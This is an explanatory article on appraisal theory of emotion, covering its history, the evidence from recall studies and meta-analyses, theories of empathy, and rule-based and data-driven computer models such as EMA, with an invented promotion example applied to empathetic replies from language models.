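# Appraisal theory as a basis for empathetic responses from language models

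## What does appraisal theory say about emotion and empathy?

Appraisal theory is a family of psychological theories which hold that emotions come from how a person evaluates an event, not from the event alone. This evaluation covers whether the event helps or hurts something they want, who caused it, how certain it is, and whether they can do anything about it. The psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus gave the approach its modern form in the 1960s, though *Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2013) traces its ideas back to Aristotle, Spinoza and Hume. Researchers have since applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people bring these systems their troubles, and a good answer depends on what the trouble means to the person.

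Take one short, invented message: "They gave the promotion to someone I trained."

Three people could send the same message about being passed over for a job in favor of a junior they had trained, and each could feel something different. Anna is angry because she believes she had earned the job. Ben is ashamed because he thinks the manager chose correctly, and that the choice exposed how little he has grown while his trainee overtook him. Carla is relieved because she had dreaded the travel and budget meetings that would have come with the job.

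| Appraisal dimension | Anna: anger | Ben: shame | Carla: relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal congruence: does it help or hinder what I want? | Hinders; I wanted the job | Hinders; I wanted the job | Helps; I did not want it |
| Agency: who or what is responsible? | My manager | Me | My manager, but I blame nobody |
| Fairness | Unfair | Fair | Hardly matters |
| My own standards | I met them | I fell short of them | Not at stake |
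| Coping potential: can I change this or adjust to it? | Fairly high; I can protest or leave | Low; I cannot undo it | High; nothing is left to deal with |

An *appraisal* is a person's evaluation, often quick and unspoken, of what an event means for them. An *appraisal dimension* is one question on which people evaluate events, and each of the table's five rows is a dimension. An *appraisal profile* is one person's set of values for one event across all the dimensions, and each of the three columns is a profile. The values are illustrative, but Anna's column agrees with what people report about anger. According to the textbook chapter *Anger*, participants from several world regions who recalled an angry episode remembered the event as unpleasant, unfair, an obstacle to their goals and caused by someone or something else.

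Carla must have feared the job offer to feel relieved at escaping it, because simply not wanting the job would not be enough. In *Emotion and Adaptation*, Smith and Lazarus (1990) expect people to feel indifferent or calm when an event affects nothing they care about, and they describe relief as what anxiety becomes once the danger has gone.

Appraisal theory rests on the claim that emotions are tied more closely to how people appraise events than to the events themselves. Moors and colleagues say that appraisal theories share the assumption that, in general, the same appraisals lead to the same emotions. Differences in appraisal then explain why people and cultures differ in their emotional responses to the same event. Their example, which fits the promotion fairly well, is that Japanese people are more likely than Americans to blame themselves for a bad outcome and feel shame, while Americans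 are more likely to blame others and get angry.

Anna doesn't have to reason through a list to make these appraisals. Moors and colleagues reject the description, sometimes made by critics, of appraisal as slow, deliberate and verbal. Most appraisal theorists allow for at least two mechanisms: a person can compute an appraisal on the spot, or a situation can trigger one stored after a similar experience. Some theorists add a sensory-motor mechanism that needs no learning, as when the ground shakes and the muscles tense. Much of this processing is fast and unconscious, and only part of the result reaches awareness. This matters when inferring appraisals from a message, because the sender may never have put them into words.

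### Arnold and Lazarus

Arnold published *Emotion and Personality* in 1960, when behaviourism had led much of English-speaking psychology to stop studying inner experience. *Arnold's theory of emotion in historical perspective* (Reisenzein, 2006) reconstructs her starting point as the everyday observation that emotions have objects. People are afraid *of* something and angry *at* someone. To feel an emotion about something, a person must therefore make a factual judgment that it has happened or may happen, and an evaluative judgment that it is good or bad for them. In Reisenzein's lottery example, someone who thinks a win would be wonderful feels no joy until she firmly believes that she has won, and if she is unsure she feels hope.

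Arnold called the evaluation "direct, immediate, intuitive". She sorted emotions along three dimensions: whether the thing is good or bad for the person, whether it is present or still absent (which for her covered both time and certainty), and how easy it is to attain, keep, avoid or put up with. In her scheme, a person who hears a rumour that the trainee is about to get the job, and sees no way to cope with it, feels fear. Once the news is announced and she believes she can live with it, she feels sorrow. None of these dimensions covers blame, which accounts for most of the difference between Anna and Ben. Arnold dealt with shame and guilt separately, using the person's own moral and social norms.

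Reisenzein argues that Arnold's theory also depends on desires, though Arnold says little about them, because to judge something good or bad *for me* is to compare it with what I desire. The example of Carla and Anna shows why desires matter, since the two believe the same facts about the promotion but have different wishes.

Lazarus kept most of Arnold's assumptions and made them part of a theory of stress and coping. He divided appraisal in two. Primary appraisal concerns whether and how an event bears on the person's well-being. Secondary appraisal concerns what the person can do about it. In the version he wrote with Craig Smith, primary appraisal has two components:

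- motivational relevance, or how much the person has at stake;
- motivational congruence, or whether the event helps or thwarts what they want (the goal congruence of the table).

Secondary appraisal has four:

- accountability, or who deserves the credit or blame;
- problem-focused coping potential, the ability to act on the situation;
- emotion-focused coping potential, the ability to adjust to it psychologically;
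- future expectancy, or whether things may get better or worse for any reason, including reasons outside the person's control.

Primary appraisal determines whether the person feels an emotion and whether it concerns a harm or a benefit. Secondary appraisal then determines which emotion it is. Smith and Lazarus also describe the result more broadly, as a "core relational theme" that sums up the person's situation in a phrase. The theme for anger is an offence against oneself or one's own, for sadness it is loss and helplessness, and for anxiety it is an ambiguous threat. The emotion keeps changing because the person's efforts to cope change the situation. If Anna appeals and loses, her anger may give way to sadness.

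Smith and Lazarus also distinguish blame from causation. Anna's manager caused her disappointment, but if head office dictated his choice, she may see that he could not have done otherwise, and her anger will then fade or shift to another target. Smith and Lazarus point out that people who must hurt others as part of their work know this, and say that they are only doing their job. Anger therefore depends on whether the person thinks the other could, and should, have acted differently, and not just on who did what.

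The other distinction is between knowledge and appraisal. Two people can agree on every fact of a situation and still feel different emotions, because each uses those facts to judge what the situation means for them. A full and accurate account of the promotion would not show whether Anna, Ben or Carla wrote it.

### Dimensions, checks and a tree

By the early 1980s, several psychologists were drawing up lists of appraisal criteria. Scherer (1993) stresses that they did so independently, which makes the overlap among their lists more interesting than if they had belonged to a single school. The lists still differ in content and structure.

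Before his work with Lazarus, Smith had taken a more empirical approach with Phoebe Ellsworth. They asked people to recall experiences of 15 emotions and rate each experience on eight candidate dimensions, then looked for independent dimensions in the ratings. Smith and Ellsworth (1985) found six: pleasantness, anticipated effort, certainty, attentional activity (whether one wants to attend to the thing or shut it out), responsibility or control by oneself as against another person, and control by the situation. Legitimacy, their name for fairness, was among the eight candidates but did not emerge as a separate dimension. That is a little awkward for the promotion example, where Anna's whole complaint seems to be unfairness. Fairness could still matter, because ratings of unfairness may correlate with ratings of unpleasantness or of someone else's control, in which case a statistical search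 for independent dimensions will combine them.

Five years later, Smith and Lazarus stopped counting pleasantness as an appraisal, arguing that it is a property of the emotional response and so cannot be one of the evaluations that cause it. They also excluded the question of who caused an event, taken by itself, because they classed the answer as knowledge. Any two studies of "appraisals" are likely to differ in this way over what they include. Moors and colleagues find substantial agreement on a core of goal relevance, goal congruence, certainty, coping potential and agency, but much less on novelty, pleasantness and compatibility with norms.

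Klaus Scherer's component process model puts appraisals in order. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory* lists four stages. The first is a relevance check, in which a person judges whether an event is new and affects anything they care about. The second covers the event's implications, including its causes, consequences and urgency. The third is coping potential, and the fourth is normative significance, which is whether the event fits the person's own standards and those of their group. Anna and Ben could appraise the lost job itself the same way in the first two stages, but they differ on coping and norms. Scherer's predictions tie Ben's shame mainly to the last stage, where he finds that he has fallen below his own standard. The emotion then feeds back into new appraisals, so anger can turn to shame within a minute. The strict order is controversial. Scherer allows the checks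 to run in parallel and claims only that their preliminary results arrive in sequence, but other appraisal theorists find even that too restrictive.

Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, in *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), arranged emotions as a tree. It first branches according to what the person is reacting to. One can be pleased or displeased at the consequences of an event, approve or disapprove of somebody's action, or like or dislike an object. Each branch divides again. Events split by whether they matter for oneself or for another person, and by whether one had been hoping for or fearing them. Actions split by whether the agent is oneself or someone else. Follow the three senders down the tree and they end up far apart:

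- Carla is reacting to an event. She feared a prospect, the prospect did not come true, and that is relief.
- Ben is reacting to an action of his own, or a failure to act, of which he disapproves. That is shame.
- Anna is on two branches at once. She disapproves of what her manager did and is displeased at what it cost her, and anger is the compound of the two.

The tree yields definite categories, and a reader can check each step. It is less useful for describing degrees of emotion or how an emotion changes over time.

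These differences of shape reflect a disagreement about what an emotion is. For Lazarus, appraisals combine into a pattern that determines an emotion such as anger, and the emotion then shapes the body's response and the urge to act. For Ellsworth and Scherer, each appraisal acts directly on the other components of emotion, so a blocked goal might change the face and the pulse before there is anything one could call anger. The two views also differ on how many emotions are possible. Two dimensions with two values each can distinguish four emotions, as Moors and colleagues observe, while seven continuous dimensions can distinguish infinitely many, most of which have no name. On the second view, an *emotion label*, the single word such as "angry" or "sad" that a person or program attaches to a text, is a rough summary that loses much of the appraisal profile. How well profiles predict what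 people feel is an empirical question, and constructionist psychologists dispute that appraisals cause emotions at all.

### Feeling for someone else

The appraisals described so far are people's appraisals of their own situations. Empathy adds an observer, and philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about what causes the observer's emotion. *An Appraisal Theory of Empathy and Other Vicarious Emotional Experiences* (Wondra, 2017) traces the disagreement to David Hume and Adam Smith, who were friends in eighteenth-century Scotland. Hume thought that seeing another person's emotion gives us an idea of it, and that the idea, if vivid enough, becomes the emotion itself. Smith thought our emotion comes from considering the other person's situation. He wrote that when we meet someone in tears, our first question is "What has befallen you?", and that our fellow-feeling is slight until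 we have an answer.

Many modern theories follow Hume. One is that we mimic other people's expressions and catch the feeling from our own faces. Another is that seeing an emotion activates the same neurons as having it. Joshua Wondra and Ellsworth follow Smith instead. In *An appraisal theory of empathy and other vicarious emotional experiences* (2015), they propose that observers appraise other people's situations on the same dimensions as their own. If the observer's appraisal resembles the other person's, the observer feels something similar. Wondra and Ellsworth reserve the word "empathy" for this case. If the appraisals differ, the observer feels a different emotion on the other's behalf, or feels little. The general term, *vicarious emotion*, covers cases that a theory of contagion explains poorly, such as anger for a friend who is only sad, or embarrassment for a speaker who is pleased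 with himself.

Wondra tested the proposal by changing a single dimension, agency. His subjects learned about a high-school student whom every college had rejected. Some were told that the student's difficult circumstances were the cause, and others that it was something a friend of his had done. In both versions, the student himself blamed his circumstances. Subjects who knew about the friend could feel angry on the student's behalf, although he was not angry, so they are unlikely to have caught the anger from him. The experiment shows that an observer's own view of who is responsible can make the observer's emotion differ from the other person's. It does not rule out contagion in other settings, and learning about a stranger from a story is very different from seeing a friend in tears.

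Expressions still matter on this account because they are evidence about a person's situation. A frightened face suggests that there is something to be afraid of. In further experiments, Wondra recorded activity in the muscles used to smile and frown, and found that subjects "mimicked" an expression less when they believed it was not a reliable sign of the person's situation. If mimicry were just a reflex, that belief should have made no difference.

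In the promotion example, a friend who reads Ben's message and thinks the manager played favourites will be indignant for him. The indignation is sincere and may even be welcome, but it is Anna's emotion, and an indignant reply ignores what hurts Ben, his belief that the decision was right. Condolences to Carla would be a different mistake, because they treat good news as bad.

Psychologists usually distinguish two kinds of empathy. *Cognitive empathy* is understanding what another person feels and why. *Affective empathy* is feeling something oneself in response to another person's emotion. Zaki and Ochsner (2016), in *Empathy*, call much the same pair "mentalizing" and "experience sharing", and add prosocial motivation, the urge to help that often follows from them. In appraisal theory, cognitive empathy with Ben means working out his appraisal profile, including the parts one thinks mistaken.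 Affective empathy, in Wondra and Ellsworth's sense of sharing an emotion, means coming to appraise the event somewhat as he does. People can have cognitive empathy without sharing the emotion. In Wondra's experiment, the subjects knew that the student blamed circumstances, but some were angry at the friend anyway.

### What a language model could supply

A language model could do the cognitive part of this, without any claim that it feels anything, by inferring the user's appraisals and writing a reply that fits them. Given Ben's message and a few earlier lines in which he criticizes himself, a model might infer that he holds himself responsible and thinks the outcome fair. A fitting reply would then address his self-blame without bringing up the manager. If the model has only the message, it may be right to infer that several appraisal profiles are possible, and the fitting reply may be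 a question. A model could also identify Ben's appraisals correctly but give him the same stock sympathy it would have given Anna, or tailor its reply to him carefully and still not help him.

Discussions of "empathetic" models easily confuse three kinds of appraisal. The first is the user's own appraisals, which the user can report better than anyone else, though not infallibly. The second is the model's guess at those appraisals, which one can compare with the user's report. The third is the appraisals that researchers attribute to the model itself, as when they ask a chatbot how *it* would feel about losing a promotion. A model could answer that question well and still completely misread the user's appraisals.

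This confusion appears in published tests. In *Theory Trace Card*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Abdurahman and colleagues (2026) examine how benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, define empathy. EmotionBench treats it as how models' "feelings change when presented with specific situations", which concerns the model, not the user. EmpatheticDialogues has raters judge on a single scale whether a reply shows understanding of the other person's feelings. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues object that such scores combine separate abilities into one number. A reply that mirrors a user's panic can score the same as one that offers steady concern, although the first might do harm. They object more to the missing theory than to bad measurement, which seems fair, because a score for "empathy" means little unless its makers say whose appraisals or feelings they scored.

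Linguistics has an unrelated "appraisal theory", Martin and White's account of how language expresses feelings and judgments. Some language-model papers use the linguistic theory, including *Evaluating Large Language Models on Social Signal Sensitivity* (Wu, Dutt and Rosé, 2024).

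## How well do appraisals explain what people feel?

Psychologists have tested appraisal theory mostly by asking people to remember an emotional event and rate how they saw it and how they felt. In hundreds of such studies, appraisals correlated with emotions. Testing whether appraisals cause emotions, as the theory claims, requires changing an appraisal and checking whether the emotion changes too, and far fewer researchers have done this.

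### Remembered emotions

In Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study, the source of the six dimensions in the previous section, almost every one of the 15 emotions that participants recalled had its own combination of ratings. Shame was hard to tell apart from guilt, and anger from contempt.

Looking back on these results in *From Appraisal to Emotion*, Ellsworth and Smith (1988) point out that some dimensions separated the emotions much better than others. Pleasantness explained the most variation across all 15 emotions, but it did little to distinguish one unpleasant emotion from another. Agency distinguished those best. People who recalled shame or guilt held themselves responsible, while people who recalled anger, contempt or disgust held someone else responsible. Those who recalled sadness, and to a lesser extent fear, thought circumstances were in control. Fear also came with strong uncertainty.

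These profiles may be neater than what people felt at the time, because they were based on memories. In a follow-up, Smith and Ellsworth questioned students before a midterm exam and again when they received their grades. Most students reported a mixture of two or more emotions, especially before the exam. Each emotion still had a recognisable profile, but with fewer appraisals. Remembered anger had involved unpleasantness, someone else's agency, effort and moderate certainty, but only the first two clearly went with anger in the exam study. Ellsworth and Smith infer that some appraisals are central to an emotion and others are merely common in typical cases. Alternatively, people trying to remember "anger" may fill in details from what they think anger is like.

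For the 1988 study they reversed the procedure. They asked 240 Stanford undergraduates to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted one of ten descriptions, none of which named an emotion. One group, for example, recalled a time when someone else was responsible for events, and another recalled a time when events were beyond anyone's control. The students wrote about car wrecks, break-ups and the deaths of friends, then rated their appraisals on 19 scales and their feelings on 25. The descriptions about agency predicted levels of anger, guilt and sadness as expected, but those about certainty and attention did not produce the expected differences. The theory predicts that uncertainty distinguishes fear from other emotions.

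### The pooled evidence

The largest summary is *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024), a meta-analysis by Gerard Yeo and Desmond Ong. They combined 2,634 results from 309 studies, covering 47 appraisals and 63 emotions, and estimated 853 links between an appraisal and an emotion. Of the links that earlier theorists had predicted, 75% were statistically significant, with an average correlation of .33, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Links that nobody had predicted also appeared, with an average correlation of .27.

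The individual links are more informative than the averages. The figures in the table below come from Yeo and Ong's *Supplementary Online Materials for Associations Between Cognitive Appraisals and Emotions* (2024). Each is an average across 5 to 49 studies, and parentheses mark values whose confidence interval includes zero.

| Emotion | The situation threatens me | Someone else is responsible | I am responsible |
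|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | .37 | .37 | (.05) |
| Sadness | .35 | .11 | .14 |
| Fear | .47 | (.07) | .22 |
| Guilt | .24 | (−.01) | .41 |
| Shame | .43 | (−.05) | .38 |

Threat is associated with all five emotions, so knowing that someone feels threatened doesn't help much in identifying which one they feel. Responsibility distinguishes the emotions much better, as it did in 1985. Fairness also helps. Across 31 studies, people were angrier when they thought the situation was less fair (−.39). This supports including fairness in Anna's profile, even though it did not emerge as a separate dimension in the early work.

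Ben's profile fits the evidence less well. His self-blame is consistent with shame. His belief that the manager chose correctly may be what hurts him, but it is not typical of shame, which has an average correlation close to zero (−.09) with seeing the situation as fair. Carla's relief fits better. The strongest correlate of relief was the sense that a threat had gone away (.69), although that figure comes from a single study.

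Some well-known predictions failed. Theorists expected angry people to feel certain about what was happening, but 14 studies together give no clear support for that. Smith and Lazarus linked sadness to helplessness, but sadness was nearly unrelated to whether people thought they could cope with the problem (−.08, 11 studies). It was more closely related to whether they thought they could cope emotionally (−.30), though only three studies measured this.

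A correlation of .37 is respectable in psychology, but it is a weak basis for judging one person. If ratings of blame and anger both follow a bell curve, about 62% of people who blame others more than the median would also be angrier than the median, compared with 38% of those who blame others less. A whole appraisal profile should predict emotion better than one dimension does, but it will not eliminate that much uncertainty.

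The correlations behind these averages also differ widely between studies. For blame and anger, Yeo and Ong estimate that the true correlation has a standard deviation of .24 across studies, so it is probably near zero in some settings and above .6 in others. Another 420 reports could not be pooled because they did not give enough statistics.

### Changing the appraisal

Most of this evidence cannot show that appraisals cause emotions. Someone who recalls being angry and blaming a colleague may have blamed the colleague first and then become angry. They may instead have already been in a bad temper and looked for someone to blame, or assigned the blame years later while telling the story. Asking about the appraisal first, as Ellsworth and Smith did in 1988, does not show whether it came first in the original event.

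Lazarus had tried a more direct method in the 1960s. He and his colleagues showed people a film of an Aboriginal Australian initiation rite, in which older men cut the genitals of adolescent boys, and varied the soundtrack. One commentary emphasized the pain and danger, another denied that the boys were suffering and presented the rite as a happy occasion, and a third described it with an anthropologist's detachment. Viewers' skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, was lower with the second and third commentaries than with the first. The images were the same, so the event alone could not explain the difference.

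This is good evidence that interpretation affects how strongly people react. It is weaker evidence for the detailed theory, because skin conductance does not distinguish fear from disgust or anger, and a detached commentary might calm viewers partly by drawing their attention away from the knife.

In *Same Situation—Different Emotions* (2007), Matthias Siemer, Iris Mauss and James Gross put every participant through the same standardised laboratory situation, which produced a variety of emotions. Participants' appraisals predicted how intensely they felt each emotion, and people who felt similar emotions had made similar appraisals. The design avoids a weakness of most recall studies, in which an angry person and a sad person are also describing different events. But the researchers measured appraisals without manipulating them, so the results don't show whether the appraisals caused the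 emotions or the emotions caused the appraisals.

Yeo and Ong compared experiments with correlational studies where they could, but no link had more than six experiments behind it. The results are mixed:

- Blaming someone else correlated with anger at .40 in 43 correlational studies. The six experiments gave a somewhat lower figure, but the difference could be chance.
- In 18 correlational studies, people who thought they could cope were less angry (−.31). In the five experiments that link practically vanished.
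- Self-blame and guilt were more strongly linked in the three experiments than in the 18 correlational studies.

Even these comparisons are imperfect tests of the theory, because in some of the pooled studies researchers induced an emotion and then measured appraisals. The current evidence that appraisals cause emotions is fairly good for agency but weak for most other dimensions.

### Cause, ingredient or result

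Some critics object that an appraisal cannot cause an emotion if it is already part of it. If "anger" means a state that includes blaming someone, then angry people blame someone by definition, and finding that they do is not a discovery. In *Appraisal Theory*, Ellsworth (2013) admits that her writings on cause have been unclear because her thoughts on it are unclear. She answers that an ingredient can also be a cause. For example, water makes a seed grow into a plant, and the plant is largely water. She thinks that noticing something new already changes heart rate, posture and feeling, and that each further appraisal changes them again, so a person does not finish appraising before having an emotion.

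Moors and colleagues make the causal claim easier to test. By "appraisal causes emotion", they mean that appraisal drives changes in the other components of emotion, namely the urge to act, the bodily response, the behaviour and the feeling. An experimenter can change an appraisal and measure any of these, as Lazarus did with skin conductance. They also make the claim more modest, since few appraisal theorists think appraisal is necessary for every such change.

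A related objection is that appraisals come after the emotion, and appraisal theorists agree that they sometimes do. Ellsworth cites her work with Dacher Keltner and Kari Edwards, which found that angry people were more likely to attribute new events to other people, while sad people were more likely to attribute them to circumstances. Moors and colleagues include this feedback in the theory, so a change in the body or in behaviour can alter the next appraisal. Anna may be angry because she blames her manager, and may then blame him for more because she is angry. This loop is plausible, but it makes any single report of blame and anger hard to interpret.

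A harder objection to answer is that participants could produce the expected correlations in their self-reports from a folk theory of emotion alone, without remembering how they had appraised anything. English speakers know that anger involves blame and that guilt involves having done wrong. People who recall blaming someone without feeling much can also report nearly the same appraisals as people who recall justified anger, so the ratings may reflect when anger would be reasonable as much as when it occurs.

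Asking people about the present makes their reports less dependent on memory. In *Appraisal-emotion relationships in daily life*, Nezlek, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2008) prompted 33 people nine times a day for two weeks to record their current appraisals and emotions. The links between appraisals and emotions that Smith and Lazarus had predicted were stronger than the others, but no emotion corresponded to just one appraisal. Folk theory could still influence such reports, since people chose the emotion words and rated the appraisals in the same sitting. Bodily measures avoid this problem, but they rarely identify a particular emotion.

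### Does each emotion have a pattern?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the idea that an emotion category has a fixed pattern. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* (2017), she argues that the brain uses concepts learned from past experience to predict and make sense of sensations from the body and the world. A person feels angry when the brain categorises the moment as anger. Instances of anger vary, and they share no single pattern in the face, body or brain. On this view, blame may describe what many angry experiences are like without being the process that produced them.

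Evidence about anger supports her on fixed patterns. In two studies published in 2003, Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues asked people to describe recent unpleasant situations in which one suspected component of anger was present or absent. The components included an obstacle to a goal, someone else's accountability, and unfairness. Blaming someone else was specific to anger, and so was one kind of unfairness, another person's arrogant sense of entitlement. But no component was necessary or sufficient for anger. For example, people sometimes got angry without blaming anyone, or blamed someone without getting angry.

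How much this damages appraisal theory depends on what the theory predicts, which its supporters have often left vague. Fernando and Kashima complain in *A Multiple Method Analysis of Appraisal-Emotion Relationships* that much of the literature gives little indication of what kind of relationship to expect between appraisals and emotions. If Kuppens and colleagues are right, anger does not require blame, but blame can still be typical of anger and make it more likely.

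Ellsworth agrees with much of Barrett's view. She too thinks that emotional experience varies continuously and that words divide it into categories, and she objects to critics who treat appraisal theorists as if they believed in a short list of basic emotions. But she argues that construction
 theories don't explain how emotions are constructed. Constructionists say that someone feels bad and aroused, and that the situation and the person's past supply the rest, but they don't specify what about the situation separates fear from grief. Appraisal theorists do propose features of the situation that might separate them.

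The two sides disagree more about what changing an appraisal would do than about the correlations. If blame helps to produce anger, persuading Anna that her manager had no choice should calm her. There is less reason to expect this if blame is only a description of her anger.

### Cultures and individuals

People may appraise the same event differently, as appraisal theory predicts, or they may make the same appraisal but feel different emotions, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

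Scherer (1997) analysed reports of joy, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt from 2,921 students in 37 countries, and found that each emotion had a broadly similar appraisal profile across world regions. Students are more alike than whole populations, so the study probably overstates the similarity. In *Proud Americans and Lucky Japanese* (2011), Toshie Imada and Ellsworth found that after a success, Americans tended to credit themselves and feel proud, while Japanese participants were more likely to credit circumstances and feel lucky.

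Individuals differ in the second way as well. Nezlek and colleagues found that the strength of the links between appraisals and emotions varied from person to person. Ellsworth observes that some people are slow to anger at someone who was thoughtless but meant no harm, while others get angry at a dog or a baby that gets in their way. She attributes such differences to finer appraisals, such as whether the harm was intentional, or to competing goals, such as wanting to see oneself as a pacifist. These explanations are often convincing, but they also make the theory hard to refute. If two people have the same appraisal profile but feel different emotions, a defender of the theory can always say that they differed on something nobody measured.

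### What a profile can tell a model

Ellsworth herself estimates that appraisal theories can get us "to the neighborhood, but not to the street address". A chatbot designer should therefore use an appraisal profile to narrow down what the user may feel, without converting it into one confident emotion label. A user who blames a manager for an unfair decision is more likely to be angry than one who blames nobody, but may be sad instead, or both angry and sad.

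The evidence also suggests that the uncertainty most worth resolving is whom the user holds responsible. The message usually makes clear that the user finds the event bad or threatening, but that appraisal fits almost every unpleasant emotion. Responsibility is often less clear from the message, and it separates anger from guilt and shame much better. If a model cannot tell whether a user is more like Anna or Ben, asking how they see the decision will help more than asking how upset they are. If Ben answers that the manager was right, the model should drop its guess that he is angry, even if that guess fits the average person.

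## How were appraisals turned into rules and data for computers?

Before large language models, researchers modeled appraisals in software in two ways. Some wrote rules that determined a simulated character's emotions. Others collected people's accounts of events, had someone rate the appraisals behind each account, and trained programs to predict the ratings. Both groups took their appraisal dimensions from psychology and had trouble finding out what an event meant to a particular person.

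### Emotions as if-then rules

The categories of Ortony, Clore and Collins appealed to programmers because every branch of the tree ends in a definite emotion. Some of the branches translate almost directly into rules:

- If an event would be bad for the character and may still happen, the character feels fear.
- If the character feared an event and it did not happen, the character feels relief.
- If the character disapproves of something they did themselves, they feel shame.
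- If the character disapproves of what someone else did, and the result is bad for them, they feel anger.

These four rules are enough to distinguish Anna, Ben and Carla if somebody has already told the program what was bad for whom and who disapproved of what. Early systems got that information from additional rules, each written for one setting. Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner (1992) covered 24 types of emotion. A typical rule made a goal in a football match desirable to any character who supported the scoring team, but a promotion would need its own rules.

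Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, describe a more general solution. Their program, whose name is short for "EMotion and Adaptation", follows the theory of Smith and Lazarus. It derives appraisals from a record of what a character wants, believes and plans, so the same appraisal rules can serve in any setting. It runs in a loop:

1. The program keeps a record of past events, the present situation and possible futures. Each state of affairs has a utility, which is positive if the character wants it and negative if not, and each future state has a probability. The record also shows which actions could bring a state about or prevent it, and who would perform them.
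2. It appraises every relevant state in the record at the same time. It checks whether the state is desirable, likely and expected, who deserves credit or blame for it, whether the character can change it, and whether something else might.
3. It matches each set of values to an emotion label and calculates an intensity.
4. It takes the strongest emotion among the states it has just been working on, after an adjustment for the character's overall mood, and chooses a coping response.
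5. The response changes either the situation or the record, and the program appraises again.

In this design, appraisal is always fast, and any delay comes from working out the facts. If Anna becomes angry an hour after the announcement, she may have needed that hour to realise that her manager had a free choice. Marsella and Gratch use this to argue against Scherer's fixed order of checks. They agree that the checks often seem to follow a typical order, but attribute this to the order in which a person learns or infers things.

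### From fear to sadness, in numbers

Suppose EMA is playing Anna in the weeks before her manager's decision. Being passed over has a utility of −10 for her, and she can do nothing about the outcome. EMA bases the intensity of a threat on its likelihood multiplied by the utility at stake, so a simple version of the calculation, ignoring the minus sign, is:

intensity = utility × likelihood

All the numbers here are invented.

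| What happens | Utility | Likelihood | Emotion and intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna hears that her trainee has applied too | −10 | 0.3 | Fear, 3 |
| She hears that the manager has praised the trainee to the directors | −10 | 0.8 | Fear, 8 |
| She tells herself that office rumours are usually wrong | −10 | 0.6 | Fear, 6 |
| The manager announces that the trainee has the job | −10 | 1.0 | Sadness, 10 |
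| She decides that the job mattered less than she had thought | −6 | 1.0 | Sadness, 6 |

EMA labels an undesirable state "fear" while its likelihood is below 1 and "sadness" once its likelihood reaches 1. For desirable states, the corresponding labels are "hope" and "joy."

The third and fifth rows are coping responses. In EMA, a character with some control tends to act, plan or look for information, while one with little control tends to change its beliefs or priorities. Marsella and Gratch call the third row's response wishful thinking, which lowers the probability of a bad outcome, and the fifth row's distancing, which lowers the importance of a goal. Both are forms of *reappraisal*, changing an emotion by changing how one evaluates the event. Wishful thinking stops working at the announcement, because characters in EMA know the present for certain.

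Suppose a colleague then tells Anna she can appeal. EMA's rule for anger requires an undesirable state, someone else to blame and at least some control. Anna already blamed her manager, and the chance to appeal gives her some control, so the program can add anger to her sadness. The rule fits her column in the opening table, but the evidence is less definite than the rule. Yeo and Ong's pooled studies did not show that people who thought they could cope were angrier.

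The version of EMA that Marsella and Gratch describe in 2009 has seven labels, for surprise, hope, joy, fear, sadness, anger and guilt. It has no rule for Ben's shame or Carla's relief. Marsella and Gratch say adding emotions would be straightforward. That is probably true of relief, since the program already tracks how likely a threat is. Shame would also need some way to represent the standards Ben thinks he failed to meet.

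### A pigeon, an umbrella and a lot of typing

Marsella and Gratch demonstrate EMA on an event they filmed by accident. They were filming actors for a study of gesture when a pigeon flew in through the window. In 2.6 seconds, an actor holding an umbrella looked startled, then afraid, then raised the umbrella as if to hit the bird, and finally seemed concerned for it.

EMA reproduces most of this sequence. An unexpected noise produces surprise. The program then adds a possible attack by the bird to its record. Because the bird is too close to hit, the character has little control, and EMA labels the emotion fear. Backing away makes room to swing the umbrella, which raises the character's control and turns fear into anger. Then the bird gets caught in the other actor's hair and may be hurt. EMA again produces anger, while the actor in the video shows something closer to sympathy. Marsella and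 Gratch trace the error to a lack of rules for emotions felt on another's behalf and suggest adding some. This omission matters for anyone building an empathetic program, though it is understandable in a model of a single character's emotions.

The match with the rest of the video is weak evidence for the theory because Marsella and Gratch chose the facts, the preferences and the timing of each action to fit what they saw. They acknowledge that many other choices were possible. They also report that EMA's predictions agreed well with people's responses in earlier studies of artificial situations, which is a fairer test.

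The demonstration also required a designer to enter a lot of information by hand. For those 2.6 seconds, Marsella and Gratch wrote eight statements about the world, such as whether the umbrella was raised, and seven possible actions with their conditions and effects. EMA had no general way to recognise intentions, so they also wrote a special rule to make the character think of an attack.

Designers mostly used such programs to give believable emotions to characters in games and training simulations. In one early EMA scenario, the program played an oncologist and a person played the mother of a boy dying of cancer. If the mother chose morphine for her son's pain, the doctor became angry, because he believed that the drug would hasten the boy's death. The designers had given that outcome a utility of −100 for the doctor, and had entered his belief that its utility for the boy was −20.

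That second number is an example of how a rule-based program could model a user. EMA can appraise an event from another person's perspective if its record includes what that person wants. For Ben, a designer would have to enter that he wanted the job, that he thinks the trainee deserved it, and that he expected more of himself. The designer would therefore have done the hard part of understanding Ben before the program ran. The rules cannot extract any of this from "They gave the promotion to someone I trained", and nobody could enter in advance the goals and beliefs of everyone who might start a conversation.

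### Asking writers and readers

Researchers who work with text used rated descriptions of events instead of hand-built models of the situation. If enough people describe events and someone rates the appraisals behind each description, a program can learn how the words relate to the ratings.

In an early attempt that relied entirely on readers' judgments, Hofmann, Troiano and colleagues (2020), in *Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text*, added appraisal ratings to 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events. In practice rounds, the annotators' agreement rose from .62 to .67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they could also see which emotion the writer had named, it reached .83. The label may have helped them understand the event, or it may have let them fill in the appraisals that usually go with the emotion, which is another form of the folk-theory problem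 from the psychological studies. Without the writers' own ratings, the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

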